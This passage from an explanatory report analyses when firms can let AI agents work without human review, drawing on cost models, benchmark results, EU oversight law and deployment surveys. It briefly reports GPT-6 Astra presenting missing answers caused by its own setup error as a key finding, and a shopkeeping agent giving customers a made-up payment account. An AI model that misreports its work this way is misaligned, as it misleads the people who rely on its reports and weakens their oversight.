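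The 20% is an assumption, but it is close to OpenAI's GDPval figures, where a review cost $86, or 24% of the $361 it cost for the expert to do the work. Using Hamilton's curve with k = 0.7, Stakenborg finds that the agent needs a 12-hour horizon to get above the floor on a 40-hour task and a 48-hour horizon on a 160-hour task. If careful review takes 30% of the employee's time, the required horizons rise to 18 and 73 hours. GPT-6 Astra, with a reported horizon of about 40 hours, would get above the floor on a week's work but not on a month's.

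The comparison is even less favorable to the agent once computing costs are included. An agent with a 40-hour horizon cost less than the employee on tasks of up to about 200 hours without review, but only up to about 82 hours with 20% review of every attempt.

The floor is probably too high, because it assumes the firm pays for a full review of every attempt. Many failures are obvious within minutes, such as a program that doesn't start. On the 160-hour task, an agent with a 40-hour horizon fails about five times for each success. If the reviewer could reject half of those failures at a glance, review would cost 72% of the employee's wages instead of 124%, and the agent would be above the floor. But Stakenborg also assumes that review catches every failure, which makes the agent look better than it is.

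### Why unverified work may spread

In a theoretical model from February 2026, Catalini and colleagues argue that review will become harder to afford as agents become cheaper. They compare two costs for each task:

- Cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- Cost to verify = reviewer's wage × feedback delay ÷ reviewer's experience

A firm gives a task to an agent when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result when doing so costs less than its safety budget. More computing power lowers the cost of automating every task but not the cost of verification, which depends on people and on how long mistakes take to show up. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to do so.

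Hiring more experienced reviewers doesn't always make verification cheaper. Suppose a junior reviewer earns $40 an hour and has five units of experience, while an expert earns $200 an hour and has 20. If a mistake takes ten hours to show up, verification in the model costs $80 with the junior and $100 with the expert, because the expert is four times as effective but earns five times as much. If the mistake takes 1,000 hours to show up, verification with the expert costs $10,000, and few firms would pay that to check a single result.

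Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer. In their model, people build it through work or deliberate practice and lose a fixed share of it each year. If people spend half their time on hands-on work and lose a tenth of their experience a year, it settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 units. If agents take over most of the work and people spend only a fifth of their time on it, experience settles at 2 units, and verification costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. As early evidence, they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

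Together, these trends enlarge the runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Once some firms profit from deploying agents on these tasks, competition pushes the rest to follow. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI reviewers would solve the problem, since they may share the agents' blind spots.

The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion. If the wholesaler's cost of review doubled to $12, the break-even loss would rise from $160 to $310, and any note with a loss between those figures would go out unreviewed. But under this rule, unreviewed work can also spread harmlessly, because agents fail less often. The zones in Catalini and colleagues' model don't depend on the failure rate, so they don't distinguish a firm that drops review because its agent has become reliable from one that drops it because experts have become too expensive.

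The formula for the cost to verify is also questionable. It counts the wait for an outcome as a cost because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. But a lawyer can check a contract against the law in an hour, even if a court doesn't test it for years. Slow feedback makes it hard to learn how good the reviewer is, but it doesn't necessarily make each review expensive. Catalini and colleagues don't measure the cost for any real task, so their forecast is best read as a warning about the direction of change.

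### Do clients punish firms that skip review?

Competition can also favor review, because clients who receive bad work may leave. Stakenborg simulated a firm that starts with 100 clients and sells them jobs that would take a person two weeks. Its agents finish a job in a few days, so each client receives ten a month. Skipping review raises the firm's margin on a delivered job from $3,259 to $8,492, but 98% of clients then notice at least one failure each month.

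If 10% of those clients leave each month, a competitor that reviews its work earns a higher monthly profit from about the seventh month and has earned more in total by about the fifteenth. After two years, the firm without review has seven clients left. If 30% leave each month, the competitor has earned more in total after about seven months, and the firm without review ends up with no clients.

Stakenborg assumed these departure rates without data from real clients. The result also depends on a very unreliable agent. For 98% of clients to notice a failure within ten jobs, they must find fault with about a third of the jobs. If they found fault with only 1%, fewer than one in ten would notice a failure in a given month, and the firm would lose about 1% of its clients and could keep its higher margin for years.

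Clients are also a weak check when they buy rarely, as with an annual audit. Stakenborg adds that a firm's own departments may be slow to notice bad work they use internally. Clients can react only to failures they see, so a cheap review that removes the obvious errors may keep them happy even if it misses the serious ones.

### Where the law requires human oversight

For some work, the law requires people to oversee the system, whatever the review costs. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides whether a citizen can get a loan, or serves as a safety component in transport or robot-assisted surgery. These rules probably wouldn't cover the wholesaler's checks on other companies, but they would cover a consumer lender's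 checks on borrowers.

Under Article 14 of the Act, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor how it works, disregard its output and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

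These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and lists the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

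Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it allows such decisions, the person generally has a right to human intervention.

If a law required a person to check every result, the firm would have to choose between a supervised agent and an employee. The checking would reduce the gain from using an agent but might not remove it. For work like the sales team's notes, the supervised agent would still cost less than a fifth as much as the employee.

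Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires proportionate oversight by people who can monitor a system and step in, so an agent could often act without approval for each decision. The rule is strictest for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act also does not set a minimum detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A firm with trained overseers and a stop button could pass a checklist even if the overseers caught only one error in seven.

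## How well do agents do real work without help?

The wholesaler's 5% failure rate was hypothetical. The best agents of late 2026 fail far more often than that on real office work when nobody helps them, although the rate varies widely with the kind of work and what counts as a failure. Reviewers miss many errors, so a firm can't count on review to make up for a high failure rate.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

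In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its employees' ordinary work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

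Epoch graded the agents' results against a checklist of what it would expect from an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

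The models came closest on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much into its graphic, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

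These two failures would cost a firm very different amounts. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but the pilot experiment produced a finished report with a plausible conclusion, and a reader would discover the mistake only by asking why a fifth of the runs had come back empty. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, saw a similar change after trying Fable 5.2 before its release. The model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts, which made the gaps harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a reviewer to spot.

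Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general AI ability.

Eleven tasks with one attempt each can't establish a failure rate. An agent that could meet the standard on a fifth of such tasks would still fail all eleven about one time in twelve. The selection of tasks also biases the results against the models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready, however much of the job the models have taken over.

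### What a 65% score means for a firm

Two agents with the same rubric score can have very different failure rates. Suppose each task's rubric has 20 items. One agent meets all 20 on 65% of the tasks and none on the rest. Another meets 13 of the 20 on every task. Both score 65%, but the first fails on 35% of its tasks and the second on all of them. Epoch's leading models were like the second agent, since all their results needed at least some revision. If an agent met 95% of the items and its misses were scattered at random, it would complete only 36% of the tasks without a fault.

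The score is more useful for estimating the cost of repair (f in the cost formulas). Suppose a research report takes an employee ten hours, or $400 at $40 an hour, and checking an agent's draft takes two hours, or $80. If fixing the draft takes another three and a half hours, or $140, the total is $220, and the agent saves $180 before its own fee. But the missing items may be the difficult ones. If the agent designed the experiment badly, the employee may have to redo everything that followed. If that takes eight hours, the total is $400 and the draft saves nothing.

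Similarly, Hong and colleagues say the models may have scored their 65% on the easier items. They suggest that this helps explain why AI has had less economic effect than its test results imply. A firm can't remove the person from a task while every result needs fixing, but it can do so quite suddenly once the last few faults disappear. When Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in February, the AI failed every task. By October, it could make at least the basic charts without a person having to fix them.

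The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, scores agents on finished jobs instead of rubric items. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has the best result, 15.8%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out eight months earlier. Newer versions of Fable have since been released, so the current figure is probably higher.

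A 15.8% success rate is too low even for a supervised agent, unless the firm can reject most of the bad work at a glance or choose in advance the projects that an agent can do. The average project is worth $600, so if a full review costs 24% as much as the work, as it did in GDPval, the firm pays $144 for each review. It needs more than six reviews on average to find one usable result, at a total cost of about $910, so it would do better to hire the freelancer.

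### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often agents finish the work its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the figures:

| Work | Period | Estimated share finished without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
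| The same | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| The same | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

Unlike the figures from Epoch's test, these come from work that somebody wanted done, but the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The rate would go up if researchers had learned which tasks agents do well, and down if they had begun delegating harder ones.

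The 46% covers only tasks that agents finished without help, so the other 54% includes both failures and tasks that an agent did perfectly after one hint. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had required at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks unaided, they finished at least another 35% with help and failed outright on fewer than 30%.

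For a firm that wants to leave an agent alone, though, the 54% is the more relevant figure. Without hints, most of the tasks that got one would fail or stall. Some would still succeed, because people sometimes step in when they don't need to.

### Does success follow narrowness?

The gap between 79% and 25% is roughly what we would expect from the argument about narrow tasks. An agent that monitors a training run, the long process in which a model learns from data, repeatedly reads the same few measurements and looks for familiar signs of trouble. If it only has to raise an alarm, it has hardly any actions to choose from. Code that serves a finished model to users has to work with particular chips, other software and heavy traffic, and a change in one part can slow down or break another.

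A clear test of success, one of the four properties of narrow tasks, explains the figures less well. Engineers can test serving code fairly clearly by measuring whether it returns the same answers as before and how fast it does so. Monitoring is harder to judge right away, because a slow decline in a training run may turn out to be harmless. If a clear test mattered most, the figures should be closer together or even reversed. The number of interdependent parts seems to explain them better, as Liebau's argument about checking would suggest. But comparing two kinds of work at one company can't separate the effects of the four properties, and OpenAI's researchers may delegate harder problems in one area than in the other.

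A manager deciding what to hand over to an agent would learn more from the kind of work than from how many hours it takes. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks in the shorter band and 35% in the longer one, a drop of 11 percentage points, while their success rates on the two kinds of work differed by 54 points. Ord's curve predicts a larger drop with length, from 46% on three-hour tasks to about 21% on six-hour tasks.

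Even 79% isn't high enough for most unsupervised work. If the wholesaler's agent failed on 21% of its notes and the other costs stayed the same, the break-even loss would be only about $46. Whether a firm could leave a monitoring agent unsupervised would depend mostly on which mistakes it made, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a missed fault can waste days of expensive computing.

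### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even the best models make occasional mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

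The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four within a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when all four tries had to succeed, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is close to what chance would produce. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right 89% of the time. If its mistakes had all fallen in a few families that it could never solve, it would have got all four right in 97% of families. So the mistakes were spread over many families, and the best models got at least one answer right in every family. METR's data on GPT-5 showed more consistent failures. A firm can avoid those by giving the tasks to a person, but it can't do that if the agent misreads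 one invoice in thirty more or less at random.

Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots by choosing questions on which a failure would be surprising, so models probably fail less often on ordinary easy work than on this exam. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A firm therefore has more reason to worry about an agent that reads photographed receipts than about one that reads typed emails.

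For some discovery work, one success is enough. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5, now an old model, five research tasks with three attempts at each. The agent improved on existing methods in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human researchers' own solution, from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had singled out. A program scored every run, so a firm with a similar setup could keep the one good result and discard the rest, paying only for computing.

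When an unsupervised agent answers customers, each customer receives its first answer, and nobody picks the best of four. The 100% score for at least one success in four tries is therefore irrelevant to the firm unless something can reliably recognize the right answer. The firm needs to know how often the first answer is right, and sometimes how often every answer in a series is right.

If each result stands alone, as the sales team's notes do, the average success rate is enough to calculate the cost. But suppose an agent reads 50 photographed receipts and adds them up for a tax return. At 97% accuracy per receipt, it gets all 50 right only 22% of the time. The less a job can tolerate a single error, the further its success rate falls below the average that a developer advertises.

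Testing an agent before deployment has the same problem. A manager who watches it handle a difficult request perfectly learns only that it can succeed, and an agent that fails half the time could do the same.

### From a failed task to a loss

A test in a simulated shop shows that an agent's failure rate is a poor measure of its financial value to a firm. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer support agents for an imaginary online retailer of computer parts. The models could search and update records of customers, products, orders and support tickets. People with experience in customer support wrote the 150 tasks and the rubrics, which a language model used to grade the results. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Much better models have come out since, so the kinds of mistake are now more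 informative than the failure rate.

In one task, a customer asked whether two Vortex Labs graphics cards would fit her computer. Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", but the database listed the name without a space. They found nothing and concluded that the shop didn't sell the cards. In another task, GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a father who wanted a refund for a delivered package that his son had ordered without permission. Kimi K2 Turbo looked up orders from August 2024 when the task called for August 2025, and then gave the year as 2025 in its answer.

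Each of these counts as one failed task, but the shop loses a sale in the first case, while a misfiled ticket takes up only a minute or two of a clerk's time once it is opened. The orders from the wrong year might do no harm, or might lead a manager to order too much stock.

Suppose a shop's support agent fails on 40% of its tasks. On 35% it misfiles something, which costs $1.50 to correct, and on 5% it loses a sale worth $50. These failures cost the shop an average of $3.03 per task. Eliminating all the misfiling would greatly improve the agent's test scores, cutting its failure rate from 40% to 5%, but would save only 53 cents per task. Eliminating the lost sales instead would save $2.50 per task, even though the failure rate would still be 35%.

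### Agents that run a business

When an agent runs a whole business, its mistakes show up in the accounts. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

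The agent lost much of this money on metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees who might have paid full price. It turned down $100 for drinks it could have bought for $15, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It was fairly good at finding suppliers.

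The shop did better in a second phase, in December 2025, when it used newer models and the agent had better records of its stock and costs. The agent also had to look up prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, but customers could still talk the agent into bad deals. A similar agent in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* gave away much of its stock, including a games console, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters were trying to trick it, which most customers wouldn't do, but a firm that leaves an agent in charge of prices should expect that some will.

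These trials come closer than any rubric to measuring what a firm wants to know, because profit reflects both how often the agent fails and how much its failures cost. But the trials are very small. The shops had little money to lose, so even a terrible decision was cheap, and a few weeks are too short to reveal a rare disaster. A single shop's losses could also be due to a bad month rather than a bad agent. Andon Labs' 2025 simulation of a vending machine business allowed repeated runs. The best model turned $500 into more than $2,200 on average, but an owner with one vending machine gets only one run, and in its worst run the model finished with less than it started with.

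More recent evidence on whether agents can pay their own way is thin. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask when an agent could keep itself going without a human sponsor. Their break-even condition is

expected revenue ≥ model fees + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + retries

In April 2026 they found limited evidence that agents could meet it for long in realistic conditions, and noted that most tests record whether an agent finishes a task but not what it spent.

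The condition is also easier to meet than the one a firm faces, because it includes the cost of computing wasted on retries but not the harm that mistakes do to customers. An agent could cover its own bills while its owner lost money compensating customers. For a firm, the right-hand side must also include pL for every task the agent does alone.

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents per post. Paying someone $40 an hour to read each post for one minute would have cost more than $1,300. The business could make money only if nobody checked the posts and any harm from bad ones fell on readers rather than the owner.

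## How much autonomy do firms allow, and what do they gain?

Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent more freedom than most firms give an agent whose work matters to them. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that firms had put to work by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 people who build agents. They analyzed the 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot. The study ran from April to November 2025, so its results describe agents much weaker than today's.

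### A few steps at a time

The builders of 60 systems reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. In 68% of the systems the agent takes at most ten steps, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Errors compound, so stopping the agent early gives a person a chance to catch one before the agent builds on it.

An agent with a low step limit can still act unsupervised. The refund agent in the kettle example pays the customer at its fourth step, so a person who checks after the tenth is too late to stop the payment. The interviews give a better idea of what the agents could do on their own. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates faults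 in a live computer system but can only read from it, and engineers decide what to do about its reports. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

These examples mostly combine cheap failures, narrow tasks and human review. Teams often restricted what the agent could do, gave it first to the firm's own employees because mistakes cost less there, and still had an expert approve the result. This can make sense under the cost formulas because review catches only some failures, so a firm still gains from making the rest rarer or cheaper. But each precaution reduces what the next one can save, and a firm that reviews work whose failures are already cheap is probably wasting money. Pan and colleagues didn't collect the cost data needed to tell how many firms do this.

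They recruited many participants through their own professional networks and interviewed only teams whose companies allowed it, so they treat their percentages as a description of leading practice in 2025, not an estimate for all firms. More recent public examples look similar. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations to plan the electricity grid, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from the companies involved or their suppliers.

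### A million agent actions

A company that provides a model can observe what agents do instead of asking the people who build them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 actions by its customers' agents, such as running code or sending a message. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

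The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, though a firm may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The 0.8% is a share of actions, and one task can involve hundreds of them. If irreversible actions were spread at random, an agent that took 100 actions would take at least one irreversible one 55% of the time. Some irreversible actions, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer, may be harmless, and a reversible mistake in a live system can be expensive before anybody reverses it.

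Claude also scored actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores fit the cost argument, but Anthropic chose the examples from the extremes of each scale. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was also among the most autonomous groups of actions, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

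A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. This fits the argument badly, because if firms withdrew their reviewers from narrow work first, people should be less involved in the simplest tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who allow more autonomy, also take on harder tasks. Either way, people seem to decide how much to review partly by how tiresome the approvals are.

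People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching for trouble. Actions the agent takes while someone watches are still fully autonomous, because they take effect before the person can object, although an engineer may check the finished change before it goes live.

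Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking a person to approve each action. The agent goes back to asking a person after the check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its apps, but it told large customers that it would notify their administrators before the change applied to them. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. How much autonomy a small firm allows may therefore depend as much on its supplier's default settings as on its own calculations.

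### Fewer plans to remove the reviewer

In the summer of 2026, the technology site VentureBeat asked business and technology staff whether their organizations would let an agent put a software change into live use after automated tests but no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of agent-using organizations that already allowed this for some changes, or were building toward it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

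VentureBeat surveyed different organizations in July and August, drawing each time on a separate group of its readers and panel members who chose to take part. Among the 140 people who answered in August, 53% had the final say over buying AI, compared with 44% in July. That difference doesn't explain the fall, because the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the two groups may have differed in ways VentureBeat didn't measure.

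VentureBeat's June survey of 157 organizations with at least 100 employees, *The agent evaluation gap*, makes it possible to distinguish what firms do now from what they plan to do. Its figures cover all respondents, including organizations without agents, so they should be compared with the August figures for all 140 respondents.

| Unreviewed changes to live software | June | August |
|---|---|---|
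| Already allow some | 34% | 27% |
| Building toward it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

Even with random samples of this size, the seven-point difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The 13-point fall in plans is less likely to be. The surveys are therefore better evidence that some organizations dropped their plans than that they took autonomy away from existing agents. The quarter of firms that already allow unreviewed changes usually allow only low-risk ones.

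Plumb notes that the data can't show what made respondents more cautious. Bad experiences are an obvious candidate, but they were already common in June, when far more organizations planned to remove the reviewer. About 54% of respondents whose organizations test their agents before release said then that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the previous year and then failed a customer, compared with 61% in August. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, a summary of the July survey, also reports that organizations that had suffered such a failure were extending autonomy faster than the rest. This doesn't mean that failures make firms bolder, because a firm that releases many agents has more chances to see one fail and also more to gain from releasing them without a reviewer.

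### Why estimates range from 5% to 59%

Other surveys report far lower and far higher shares of firms letting AI act alone. *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, gives customer data from Progress Software, which owns the data analysis platform Domo. About 5% of customers using Domo's AI let agents run workflows automatically, while about 90% use agents to explore and query their data. Firms buy Domo mainly to look at data, so its agents have fewer opportunities to act than support or coding agents.

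In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, a similarly low 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Fortune, 2025). Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine work. A firm can let hundreds of agents act alone on minor tasks and still not be counted in the 6%.

At the other end, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The share was 56% for process automation, which has long meant software that follows fixed rules, and 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents. If managers allowed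 autonomy according to how often a system fails, the gap between these two would probably be larger.

Agents can also have more autonomy in practice than company policy allows. In the same survey, 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. An agent meant to be supervised can become fully autonomous when staff are too busy to check its work, or when reviewers click through prompts.

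### What firms gain

Autonomy is worth having only if it makes or saves money, and the evidence that it does is weaker. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills) describes Genpact's 2026 survey of 2,005 executives. Genpact builds agents for clients and helps them reorganize their work around AI. In the survey, 79% reported agents in production, with 27% reporting isolated uses and 20% reporting broad use across the business. On average, 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded over the previous 24 months had delivered the value they expected.

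The 49% covers all AI initiatives, not just agents, and Genpact's head of research acknowledged that even the "agents in production" might include chatbots and writing assistants. An initiative can also pay off and still count as a disappointment, for example if a firm expected to save $1 million and saved $800,000. The executives judged the results themselves, and only 15% said their organizations had fully connected their AI spending to profits and losses.

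Genpact mostly blames the way firms organize work. The most common obstacle, which 46% of executives named, was finding a use for the time AI frees. If an agent saves ten accounts clerks half an hour a day each, that time is worth $1,000 a week at $40 an hour. But the firm still pays the clerks the same wages, so it gains only if it gives them other work or leaves a vacancy unfilled. The formulas for comparing an agent with an employee count the employee's wage as saved, so they overstate the gain for a firm that does neither.

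Genpact has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells the remedy, and it was sponsoring a Newsweek webinar on the subject when the article appeared. Almost half of the firms it ranks as "Leaders" had tied AI to their profits, compared with 7% of the others. But Genpact had just made value one of its ranking criteria, so the Leaders do better partly by definition.

Unreliable agents could lead to much the same complaint. If a clerk has to check every invoice an agent matches, the agent saves only scattered minutes, which a firm can't easily turn into a smaller payroll. If the agent could take over the whole task, the clerk would have longer stretches of free time. Review may therefore be part of the reason firms have trouble turning freed time into savings. To separate the two causes, Genpact would have needed to compare initiatives where a person still checked the results with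 those where nobody did.

Genpact gives one example of the second kind. In one of its legal entities, about 40% of journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts, go through without manual intervention. Bookkeeping is fairly narrow work, and the rule that debits must equal credits catches some mistakes. Mills's article gives no error rate for these entries, so the saving could be smaller than it looks.

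People who build agents are more positive about the gains. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 83% of those who had evaluated an alternative preferred the agent to ordinary software or people. Teams they interviewed said their agents worked about ten times as fast as people and that model fees were negligible compared with the experts' wages. But only 39% of builders had compared their system with an alternative. The survey also covered people whose agents had reached at least a pilot, and teams that gave up earlier would probably have been less positive.

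### Customer support, priced by the request

Customer support seems well suited to full autonomy, because many requests are alike and most wrong answers do little harm. Some suppliers charge by result. When the software company Intercom introduced its support agent, Fin, in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each request the agent resolved. A request counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so the count included people who gave up.

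Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop receives 10,000 requests a month. Staff spend an average of nine minutes on each, so at $40 an hour a request costs $6 and the monthly total is $60,000. The shop then adopts an agent that resolves 65% of the requests at 99 cents each and hands the rest to staff. The agent resolves the easier requests, so those left take staff an average of 15 minutes each and cost $35,000, which brings the new total to $41,435. A manager who assumed that the remaining requests still took nine minutes would expect a total of $27,435 and overstate the monthly saving by $14,000.

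Suppose also that a tenth of the "resolved" requests are really failures. A clerk could spend two minutes checking each of these answers before it went out, which would cost $1.33. If the clerk caught 80% of the wrong answers and fixed each for $4, checking would save money once a failure cost the shop more than about $21. If a failure cost more than about $60, the shop would do better to have its staff handle every request, assuming they made no mistakes.

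A wrong delivery date will usually cost less than $21, but a wrong refund may cost far more. Princeton researchers who track agent reliability found that the newest models they tested broke fewer rules overall, but that incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violations. A shop could therefore let an agent answer questions about parcels on its own but require approval for refunds above a set amount, as in the kettle example. Pan and colleagues found similar approval steps in agents that deal with customers.

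An agent can hand difficult requests to staff only if it recognizes them. In one task from Ritchie and colleagues' simulated shop, a customer who wanted a better graphics card added that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". She meant this to help find her account, but GPT-5 took it as an instruction to change the name. An agent that misunderstands a request in this way has no reason to call a person. Charging per resolution doesn't help, because the supplier earns nothing when its agent hands over a request, while a bad answer harms the shop.

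Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm changing course on AI in customer support. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

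Klarna kept its AI agent for most support chats and added people for the rest, which moved it toward the division of labor that the cost argument supports. Its experience doesn't prove that support agents don't work, as is sometimes claimed, but it does show how a firm can underestimate the loss per failure. The number of chats an agent handles is a poor measure of how well it handles them, and a customer who gets a poor answer may take their business elsewhere. Some requests are also worth giving to a person even when an agent would get the facts right, because the customer wants to deal with a person.

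### One engineer and half a million lines

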